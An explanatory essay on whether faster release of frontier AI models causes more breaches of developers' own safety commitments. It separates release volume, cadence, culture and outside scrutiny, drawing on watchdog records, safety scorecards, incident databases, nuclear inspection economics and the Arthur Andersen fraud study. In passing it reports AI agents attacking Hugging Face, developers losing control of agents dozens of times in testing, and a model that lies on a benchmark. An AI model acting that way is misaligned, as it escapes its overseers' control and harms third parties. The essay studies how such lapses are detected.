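# Does Faster Release Cause More AI Safety Lapses? Separating Release Volume from Scrutiny and Firm Culture

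## What a lapse record counts, and four reasons it can be high

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety commitments. These state which dangerous abilities the companies will test a model for before release, what they will do if they find one, and what they will tell the public. Journalists and watchdog groups compare these commitments with what the companies do, and the mismatches they find form each developer's public lapse record. Even if the developer that releases the most models also has the longest record, the record alone cannot show that fast release causes safety lapses. Fast release may cause them, but a developer that releases more also has more occasions to fail, outsiders may watch it more closely, and it may be careless at any speed.

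### What developers promise and how they fall short

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the model-evaluation organisation METR. In most frameworks, the developer names a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It commits to testing whether a model has reached that threshold and describes the safeguards it will put in place before releasing one that has. It then reports the tests in a system card, which some firms call a model card, published with the model.

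Governments have reinforced these policies somewhat. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies voluntarily undertook to publish a framework and to assess a model's risks before deploying it. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as that summary. The law largely lets the developer decide how strict its framework is.

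A lapse is a case in which a developer failed to meet its own published safety commitment, or is credibly alleged to have failed. Some lapses involve paperwork, such as a system card that comes out after the model or a promised document that misses its deadline. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts cases from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In one, Elon Musk's company xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. A system card can also appear on time but be incomplete. OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits it to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards of three later releases contain no tiers. OpenAI told her it was confident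 that it complies with the law.

Other lapses concern tests. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on one reasoning benchmark. Google promises in its framework to run a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked for one, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. Outsiders cannot tell from these answers whether Google skipped a test or ran it without publishing the results.

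Sometimes the developer runs the test but allegedly omits the safeguard that the result calls for. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog, argues that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that can also work autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project answered in Fortune (2026) that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

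No independent body settles such disputes before a model ships, so a lapse record mixes plain failures with contested ones. Its length depends partly on how readily the compiler accepts allegations, and partly on how much each developer promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks against a common list of criteria. The median score was 18%, while a composite of the best score any developer reached on each criterion was 54%. The same conduct can therefore be a lapse at a firm with a demanding framework but not at a firm with a less demanding one. Suppose two firms each keep any given promise 97% of the time, and failures are independent. If one makes 5 promises about each release and the other makes 15, the first breaks at least one promise on about 14% of its releases and the second on about 37%.

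A developer can also reduce its future lapse count by withdrawing a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found the same tendency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Withdrawing a promise may matter more for safety than publishing a system card late, but it doesn't count as a lapse.

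### Where the four explanations enter the count

For lapses that happen at a release, the expected length of a record over some period is a product of three numbers:

recorded lapses = releases × chance of a lapse per release × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of actual lapses that enter the record. The equation is true by definition. Multiplying the number of releases by the chance of a lapse gives the expected number of actual lapses, and multiplying that by the detection rate gives the expected number that outsiders know about. If one release can break several promises, the average number of lapses per release replaces the chance of a lapse. Lapses not tied to a release, such as xAI's late framework, need a separate count.

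Higher release volume, meaning more releases in the period, adds lapses to the record even if nothing else changes. A firm that lapses on 10% of its releases can expect 0.6 lapses in a year with 6 releases and 1.2 in a year with 12, though it has become no more careless.

The cadence effect is the change in the chance of a lapse at each release when releases come closer together. Testers may have fewer days per model, or the same few people may have to write two system cards in a month. If the firm with 12 releases now lapses on 15% of them because of the rush, the expected number of lapses is 1.8. That is 1.2 more than in the slow year, with 0.6 due to volume alone and 0.6 due to the cadence effect.

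If only volume matters, a rule that makes developers spread the same 12 releases over two years halves the lapses per year but leaves the total at 1.2. If there is a cadence effect, the rule also lowers the total. People who say "releasing fast is dangerous" usually mean that there is a cadence effect, but a raw count of lapses cannot distinguish it from the effect of volume.

Firm culture, meaning a firm's lasting habits and priorities about safety, also affects the chance of a lapse, whatever the pace of release. Managers who treat the framework as a formality will skip steps even when they have six months to spare. They may also release more often, so culture can raise the number of releases too.

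Scrutiny is the effort that journalists, watchdogs, regulators and the firm itself put into finding lapses, and it affects the detection rate. Nobody knows what that rate is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance are limited, public information is scarce and standardised external audits do not exist. An episode at xAI suggests how much detection depends on somebody looking. The company's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The breach was visible in company documents, but according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, it went unreported until AI Lab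 Watch, another watchdog, pointed it out.

That watchdog could find the breach only because the score had been published. Disclosure thus raises the share of lapses that are detected, so an open firm can have a longer record than a secretive one that behaves worse. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex likewise draws on a passage in OpenAI's own safety report, where the company concedes that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Even careful scoring exercises have this problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

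### Two firms with misleading records

In one year, a hypothetical Firm A makes 12 releases and lapses on 10% of them. It is well known, and outsiders record 80% of its lapses. In the same year, a hypothetical Firm B makes 4 releases and lapses on 20% of them, but few people watch it, and outsiders record only 40% of its lapses.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 12 | 4 |
| Chance of a lapse per release | 10% | 20% |
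| Expected actual lapses | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Expected recorded lapses | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Recorded lapses per release | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A has three times as many recorded lapses as B, but it also releases more models. Dividing by the number of releases gives both firms a rate of 0.08, even though B is twice as likely to lapse on each release. This division corrects for volume but not for scrutiny, and here the difference in scrutiny exactly offsets the difference in conduct. To recover the true chances, an analyst would also have to divide by the share of each firm's lapses that gets recorded, 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Nobody has these figures for real developers.

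A still produces more actual lapses in the year, 1.2 against B's 0.8, which matters to anyone concerned with total harm. But this difference is little evidence about whether A's pace makes its releases riskier. Counts this small are also noisy. If releases are independent of one another, A has no recorded lapses in about 37% of years and B has none in about 72%, and A has more recorded lapses than B in only about half of years.

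### How the causes act on one another

The three factors are fixed and separate in the example, but they affect each other in a real company, so dividing one out does not settle the question.

A firm's culture can set how fast it releases products. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches at OpenAI, resigned in 2026 and published an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him tracing the company's approach to safety to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Because Robinson saw the work from inside, his account is good evidence that haste and lack of care went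 together at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about which caused the other, because he blames the pace and the culture, and an optimistic culture would produce both haste and lack of care.

Pace can change culture in turn. Staff who repeatedly see models released with known flaws may come to regard that as normal. OpenAI calls its habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge "iterative deployment", and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, has said he regrets helping to spread the idea. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Brundage objects that the term gave "license to sloppiness". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, calling the practice a massive success because it is how the industry learned where the dangers lie. If Brundage is right, earlier haste caused part of what looks like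 culture, and an analyst who controls for all of culture will leave out some of the harm that haste did.

Releases also attract scrutiny, because each one gives reporters something to write about and watchdogs a new system card to check. Past lapses attract further scrutiny. Forlini calls the missing assessment of "loss of control" striking because recent incidents with rogue AI agents had drawn attention to that risk. A long record of lapses may therefore make a developer's later lapses more likely to be detected, and a small initial difference between two firms' records can grow even while the firms behave alike.

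### What comparing a firm with itself can remove

Culture is a confounder because it influences both how fast a firm releases and how often it lapses, so the two can rise together even if speed doesn't cause lapses. Suppose a careless firm lapses on 15% of its releases in a slow year and 18% in a fast one, while a careful firm lapses on 5% and 8%. Releasing faster adds three percentage points at either firm. If the careless firm is usually fast and the careful firm usually slow, an observer who compares them sees 18% against 5% and may attribute all thirteen points to speed, although ten of them come from culture.

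A within-firm comparison sets one firm's fast periods against its own slow ones. For the careless firm, the figures are 18% in the fast year and 15% in the slow year, and the difference of three percentage points is the cadence effect. Anything about the firm that stays the same in both years cancels out, so the observer does not have to define or measure its culture.

The method removes only the effects of factors that stay constant, and scrutiny rarely does. If outsiders recorded 40% of the careless firm's lapses in the slow year and 80% in the fast one, its recorded lapses per release would rise from 0.06 to 0.144. Faster release would appear to have more than doubled the chance of a lapse, when the true chance had risen by a fifth. SB 53 is one reason to expect such a shift, because from January 2026 a firm that broke a promise could also be breaking the law, which gave watchdogs more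 reason to look for broken promises.

Culture can also change. Fortune (2024) reported that when Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he said safety culture had taken "a backseat to shiny products" over the preceding years. If he was right, a comparison of OpenAI's early and later releases does not hold its culture constant. A developer's promises change too. Omitting risk tiers could not have counted as a lapse for OpenAI before May 2026, because it had not yet promised them, and the question of extra safeguards arose for GPT-5.3-Codex only because the model was capable enough to be rated "High". As models improve, they cross more thresholds, and each release brings more obligations that a developer can fail to meet. If releases also speed up over the same years, lapses due to the added obligations will look like an effect of faster release.

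Developers also choose when to slow down. In its reply to Robinson, OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. If a firm slows down whenever it is worried about a model, its riskiest releases will fall in its slow periods, and comparing these with its fast periods will understate the cadence effect or even make fast releases look safe. To get around this, researchers in other fields have looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the pace for reasons unrelated to the product's risk. One example is a legal deadline that stays fixed whatever state the product is in.

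## Comparing developers side by side

Outside groups have published several comparisons of AI developers, but these measure different things and can't simply be matched against the number of models each company has released. The Midas Project collects alleged violations, two scorecards grade companies mostly on what they publish, and incident databases gather news reports of harm. None of them measures the chance of a lapse per release. Openness also tends to raise a company's scorecard grade while lengthening its list of known failures.

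### What Watchtower records

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a public dashboard that, according to Gallagher, tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group typically checks a sentence from a company's framework against what the company published about a model. Sometimes it also asks the company to explain a mismatch, as it did with Google over the updated Deep Think mode. This approach suits promises with a clear criterion, such as xAI's limit on how often a model may lie. It is much less likely to reveal that a company ran a test badly if the company described the test well.

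An entry on Watchtower is not necessarily a lapse. Gallagher recounts that just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law, while its more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Doing so broke no published promise. The Midas Project also says on its website that it checks companies against industry norms as well as their own policies, and a company can depart from a norm it never promised to follow. Counting lapses therefore requires sorting the entries first.

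One decision can also produce several allegations. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report, names the three OpenAI releases that the Midas Project faults for missing risk tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed these models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and says that the May document explains how its practices line up with regulation. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI's single choice of which policy to report against produced a lapse at every release, so the count would have grown with release volume even if OpenAI had rushed none of the three. The count is two or three, depending on whether the preview is treated as a separate release.

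The Midas Project has limited resources, so its choice of which developers to watch affects which lapses it finds. It was founded in early 2024 and is funded by donations, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. Two projects on its home page, an open letter and a collection of documents called The OpenAI Files, are only about OpenAI, and no other developer has its own project there. OpenAI's prominence may well justify the extra attention, but that attention probably raises the detection rate at OpenAI relative to its competitors. The group is also an advocate. Fortune quotes its founder, Tyler Johnston, calling the alleged violation over GPT-5.3-Codex "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

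The advocacy group's allegations may be right, and readers can check many of them against the companies' own documents. But readers can't calculate a violation rate from a list of violations unless its compilers also report which releases they examined and found compliant.

### What the two scorecards grade

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had met their voluntary commitments to the White House. Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers divided the text into 30 verbatim excerpts and used each as an indicator. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The team then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for an indicator if they found enough evidence that the company had met it. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of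 company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the published abstract and 53% in another version.

A missing point means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, which does not show that the company broke a promise. The companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. A point can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even where other conduct contradicted it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations,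 although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. This is fair to the companies, but it means that a lapse uncovered by a journalist could not lower a company's score. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked only at the company's flagship. A developer that followed its rules for the flagship but ignored them for five smaller models would have scored the same as one that followed them for all six. OpenAI's first place therefore shows that it had documented more of its practices than the others, but is weak evidence of how often it lapsed.

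The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, gathered up to June 3, 2026. Institute staff collected company documents, benchmark results and news reports on nine companies, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall score, on the American scale where 4.0 is an A.

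Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Small gaps deserve little weight. In the institute's report, OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the table and a C+ in the text, and Axios reported the C.

The index does cover some conduct. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies carried out, and a new indicator covers major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. But that indicator is one of nine in its domain, and much of the evidence comes from the companies. The institute says it cannot independently verify their claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. xAI did not answer this year, for the first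 time, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers also found serious gaps in its testing, so the missing survey response is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

The institute concedes that its index's focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, so a high score is weak evidence of a careful culture. It also reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no safety framework. This lowers their grades but also keeps their lapse records shorter, because they have made few commitments they could breach, apart from pledges signed with governments.

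### Why the fastest releasers get the best grades

*Plotting AI model release cadence* (SwiftAlerts, June 2026) is an informal count of major releases since the start of 2023. It lists 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek. SwiftAlerts made the count to test a claim that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up while other developers were not. The count includes flagship models and major new versions but not point releases or minor updates.

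SwiftAlerts admits that this distinction is not sharp, and its examples of major releases include GPT-5.5. The count also includes no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, although Meta launched a successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Adding it would bring Meta's total to 8, the same as Google's.

The published release count ranks these five developers in the same order as the safety index. If grades and release counts were unrelated, a perfect match among five companies would occur by chance only once in 120 times, so chance is a poor explanation. With so few companies, though, reclassifying a single release can break the match. A reader might conclude that releasing fast is safe, or even that it makes a company safer.

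That conclusion does not follow, because the reviewers did not grade lapses per release. A company can earn a good grade for an excellent published framework and then break it at every third release. Frequent releases may also raise a company's grade, because each new model usually comes with a system card that gives reviewers more evidence of testing.

Resources are a likely confounder. A developer with more money, staff and computing power can train more models and also hire people to write a detailed framework, arrange outside testing and fill in surveys. Suppose doubling a company's safety staff raises its index score by 0.5, and each extra release per year lowers it by 0.1 because the staff have less time for each model. A company that doubles its safety staff and adds two releases a year would then score 0.3 higher. If companies differed in this way, those that released more often would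 have better scores, even though each extra release lowered a company's score.

The results from Wang and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74% on their rubric, against 41% for the other ten companies. Most of the members are very large or very well funded. But the forum also publishes guidance that may help its members meet such commitments. Wealth alone does not produce a high score, since Apple came last and Nvidia scored only 50%. A company's spending on developing and testing advanced models probably matters more than its overall size.

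Changes over time offer a slightly better test, because they compare each company with itself. According to SwiftAlerts, Google's line was nearly flat through 2025 and then rose steeply in the second quarter of 2026. Its grade was a C in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. Meta, with at most one major release between the editions, rose from a D to a D+, and reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework. OpenAI had been speeding up its releases and slipped from a C+ to a C. These results are consistent with pace doing some harm, but the grade changes are tiny. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, and either change could shift a grade by one step.

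### Which releases to count

How well the grades match the releases also depends on what counts as a release. The *AI Model Release Tracker*, from the aggregator website LM Market Cap, includes the smaller and specialised variants that SwiftAlerts leaves out. Over a 180-day window in 2026, it lists 32 releases for OpenAI, 18 for Google and 16 for Anthropic. OpenAI's total for that half-year is almost three times what SwiftAlerts lists for it over three and a half years.

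| Developer | Score from the Future of Life Institute | Score from Wang and colleagues | Major releases, 2023 to mid-2026 (SwiftAlerts) | Releases with variants, 180 days (LM Market Cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | 13 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 11 | 32 |
| Google | 2.01 | 77% | 8 | 18 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | not scored | 5 | 7 |

When variants are included, Anthropic drops from first to third in number of releases, and the ranking by releases no longer matches the ranking by grade. Alibaba, which SwiftAlerts did not include, weakens the pattern further. With 11 releases on LM Market Cap's list, it has more than Meta but a lower grade. The two counts cover different periods, so part of the change may come from timing rather than the counting rule.

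The choice of release count can reverse a comparison of lapse rates without any change in either company's conduct. Suppose outsiders had recorded six lapses each at OpenAI and Anthropic. Divided by major releases, that is 0.55 per release at OpenAI and 0.46 at Anthropic, so OpenAI's rate is somewhat higher. If the six lapses had instead occurred over the 180 days that LM Market Cap covers, the rates would be 0.19 at OpenAI and 0.38 at Anthropic, making Anthropic's rate twice as high.

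A count of major models is a particularly poor denominator for the lapses that watchdogs and reporters have alleged, because several involved other kinds of releases. GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 are coding models, and Google describes the updated Deep Think as a mode of an existing model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the product. Dividing such cases by the number of major models includes lapses at releases that the denominator leaves out, which inflates the rate most for companies that release many variants.

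Leaving these cases out of the numerator as well would make the calculation consistent, but it would also discard the evidence that is probably most useful for detecting an effect of release pace. Variants can follow one another within weeks, and a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to rely on tests it ran on an earlier model. Google at first defended the Deep Think update on these grounds. If haste leads companies to skip steps, they may well skip them for variants rather than for flagship launches prepared over months.

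Counting every variant has the opposite problem. Some variants are cheaper or smaller versions of a model the company has already tested, and its framework may require nothing new for them. A developer that releases many of these will have a low lapse rate simply because its commitments required nothing for most of its releases.

A company's lapse rate should be calculated over the number of releases at which a commitment applied. Counting those releases requires reading each company's framework and applying it to each release, and some cases will still be disputed. For example, Google and the Midas Project disagree about whether Google owed a new evaluation for Deep Think. An analyst must therefore partly decide whether a lapse occurred before knowing how many releases to divide by. The sensible course is to calculate the rate on both readings and check whether the ranking of companies changes.

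### Incident databases and the press

Press-based databases gather reports about every company in one place, so they seem to avoid these difficulties. The AI Incident Database, which the researcher Sean McGregor began work on in 2018, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems, including self-driving car crashes, deepfake fraud and chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide.

Few of these incidents are lapses by the developer. A fraudster can misuse a model even if its developer kept every promise, and skipping a required test doesn't always lead to harm. The number of incidents also depends heavily on how many people use a product. If two chatbots are alike except that one has ten times as many users, that one will have about ten times as many incidents, however often either company releases a model. A comparison of incident counts across companies therefore needs to divide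 by usage rather than release volume.

*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), published on the database's own blog, describes how the press shapes what the database contains. The researchers grouped its reports by similarity of language and tracked how the groups changed over time. Reports about robots were prominent between 2015 and 2018 and then declined sharply, which the researchers interpret as a shift in journalists' interests. Reports about ChatGPT and similar systems surged after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The researchers list political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes among the forces that can influence coverage. The paper is student work and was not peer reviewed, but it gives good reason to doubt that a rise in reports means an equal rise in incidents.

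Changes in how the database collects incidents also distort the counts. Chen and colleagues found fewer reports for 2022 and attributed the dip to limits on what the database took in that year, rather than to fewer incidents. They concluded that nobody can work out the total number of incidents from the database. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, acknowledges that the editors keep revising their criteria for admitting an incident. Counts for two years may therefore differ because the criteria changed.

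Other trackers also depend on news coverage. One entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards concerns an actress whose representatives accuse an AI company of using her name and images without permission. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the explanation for classing the case as an incident refers to what a news article describes. Such a system can process far more articles than human editors could, but it cannot include an incident that no outlet covered. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents already in the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps. Agreement between these trackers is weak confirmation because they can all draw on the same news stories.

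To correct for press attention, an analyst would need to know how much coverage each developer receives. Dividing incidents by the total number of articles about a company would overcorrect, because incidents generate articles and so increase the denominator. Coverage of unrelated subjects, such as funding rounds or new offices, would better indicate how closely reporters follow a company when there are no incidents. It would still be an imperfect measure, because a reporter who covers a company's finances may never read its system cards.

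### Why openness lengthens a record

Companies know the most about what goes wrong with their systems, but they have strong reasons not to disclose it. McGregor argues that the main reason is legal. Under American law, people who sue for damages must show that they were harmed, and a company's written account of harm may become evidence against it. He points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, but they seldom share accounts of incidents with outsiders.

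A company that breaks with this habit makes itself look worse. Suppose two developers each had 20 safety failures last year, and outsiders discovered three at each. The first developer investigates, finds its remaining 17 and publishes them, while the second publishes nothing. The first now has 20 failures on record and the second has three, although they behaved identically until the investigation and the first did more to learn from its mistakes.

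Something like this may have happened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents only after OpenAI revealed its own. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. His office claims the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed out that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one.

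The attorney general accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry and of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and no court has yet tested these claims. But his office says the figure of 80 is based on what OpenAI has admitted. Another developer's total could be lower because it lost control of its agents less often, or because it searched its logs less thoroughly and told the public less. Until someone searches every developer's logs in the same way, differences between such totals will reflect both how the companies behaved and how hard they looked.

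## Estimating what goes undetected: nuclear inspections and Arthur Andersen's clients

Nuclear regulators and financial auditors also know only about the misconduct that somebody finds. Economists have estimated how much goes undetected, either by comparing what different inspectors find at the same plants or by studying an event that suddenly put some firms under much closer scrutiny than others. Research on French reactors also offers a way to distinguish safer conduct from less candid reporting. None of these methods transfers directly to AI developers, but each shows what data outsiders would need.

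### Comparing inspectors at the same plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects commercial reactors for violations of its safety rules. It found 12,170 between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. A plant with few violations on file may be well run, or its inspectors may have missed many. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to separate these possibilities.

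His model combines two equations. The first describes how often violations occur at a plant during each inspection period, given the plant's characteristics. The second describes the chance that an inspector detects a violation, which can differ between inspectors. As with lapses, the expected number of recorded violations is the expected number of actual violations multiplied by the detection rate.

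A single inspection cannot separate these two factors, but many inspections can go a long way if several inspectors visit the same plants. Suppose a plant called North has five violations per period and a plant called South has three. A thorough inspector finds 80% of them, and a lax one finds 40%. On average, they record the following:

| | Thorough inspector | Lax inspector |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4.0 | 2.0 |
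| South | 2.4 | 1.2 |

An analyst sees only these four averages. At both plants the thorough inspector records twice as many violations as the lax one, so her detection rate must be twice his. Both inspectors record two-thirds more violations at North than at South, so North must have two-thirds more. The analyst can compare the plants this way without knowing how many violations either one had.

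Raw counts could give the opposite ranking. If the lax inspector does nine in ten inspections at North and the thorough one does nine in ten at South, they will record an average of 2.2 violations per inspection at North and about 2.3 at South. The model corrects for this by using the few inspections for which the inspectors swapped plants. Feinstein therefore used his models to rank plants by their propensity to violate the rules rather than by their recorded violations.

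He also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, because one inspector may find a problem that another missed. He examined how undetected violations relate to "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term for events it considers significant for public health or safety. This is a useful check on the model because, if its estimates of undetected violations are accurate, plants with more of them should probably have more trouble later.

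The method fails if each plant has only one inspector. If an analyst knew only that the lax inspector recorded 2.0 violations at North and the thorough one recorded 2.4 at South, the analyst could not tell whether the difference came from the plants or the inspectors. The NRC assigns resident inspectors to each plant, so the comparison works only if other staff also inspect there or residents move between plants.

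Inspectors can also differ in strictness. GAO notes that NRC staff must use professional judgement to decide whether a concern counts as a violation. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, compared the NRC's public reports with secret reports by the nuclear industry's inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings the industry's inspectors identified. The NRC's inspectors had access to those findings, so they may have known about many of the missing problems and judged them too minor to report.

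### Why relative rates are easier to estimate than absolute ones

The averages in the table would be the same if North had 4 violations and South had 2.4, and the thorough inspector found all of them while the lax one found half. More inspections by the same two people would not show which version is true. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) explains, in a similar example, that frequent evasion with poor detection can produce the same data as rare evasion with good detection, because the data depend only on the evasion rate multiplied by the detection rate.

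Under other mathematical assumptions the data do determine an absolute detection rate, but the estimate then depends on those assumptions. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) make this criticism of the nuclear model in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, arguing that its assumptions about unobserved factors are strong and rather arbitrary because no economic theory supports them.

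The tax research suggests that how much evasion is found can depend greatly on who inspects. Feinstein analysed 2,267 US tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, all audited by the tax authority for research. In each year, 43 examiners had each handled at least 15 of these returns. Some of them found evasion in about a quarter of their cases and others in more than nine-tenths. Even after he controlled for the type of taxpayer, differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did.

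Feinstein estimated that examiners detected about half of the income that people failed to report. He warns against relying on the exact figure, but the tax authority's own estimate gives it some independent support. That estimate came largely from re-examining returns with information that ordinary auditors lacked. It put total unpaid tax for 1987 at $84.9 billion, compared with Feinstein's $83.7 billion. Both totals use the same figures for corporations and for people who filed no return, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

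Feinstein also describes a direct way to determine the absolute level. If the tax authority gave a set of reference cases to its best examiners, and they found nearly everything, their results would show how much evasion there was. Analysts could then work out what share other examiners usually detect.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, when an accounting scandal engulfed its client Enron. Andersen soon collapsed, and its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. So did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment, because hundreds of companies came under greater scrutiny for something their auditor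 had done.

They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so the added scrutiny could expose these frauds but could not have deterred anyone from starting them. For either group of companies:

share of companies exposed = share committing fraud × detection rate

Dividing this equation for other companies by the same equation for former Andersen clients gives:

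exposed share, others ÷ exposed share, former clients = (fraud rate, others × detection rate, others) ÷ (fraud rate, former clients × detection rate, former clients)

Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's former clients and other companies were equally likely to commit fraud before the collapse, so the fraud rates cancel. They also assume that the added scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients, so that group's detection rate is 1. The detection rate in normal times is then the share of other companies with exposed fraud divided by the share of former clients with exposed fraud, and both shares are observable.

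The sample contained 353 former clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. One measure of misconduct was restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The researchers left out restatements due to clerical errors. Their totals imply that 51 former clients (14.4%) and 117 other companies (4.9%) restated accounts. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a detection rate of 0.34.

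Frauds exposed by auditors gave a similar rate of 0.29, but there were only 21 of them, and the published figures imply that 7 were at former clients. The rate would have been 0.34 if 6 had been at former clients, or 0.26 if 8 had. The researchers combined the two measures into a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. By this estimate, about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected.

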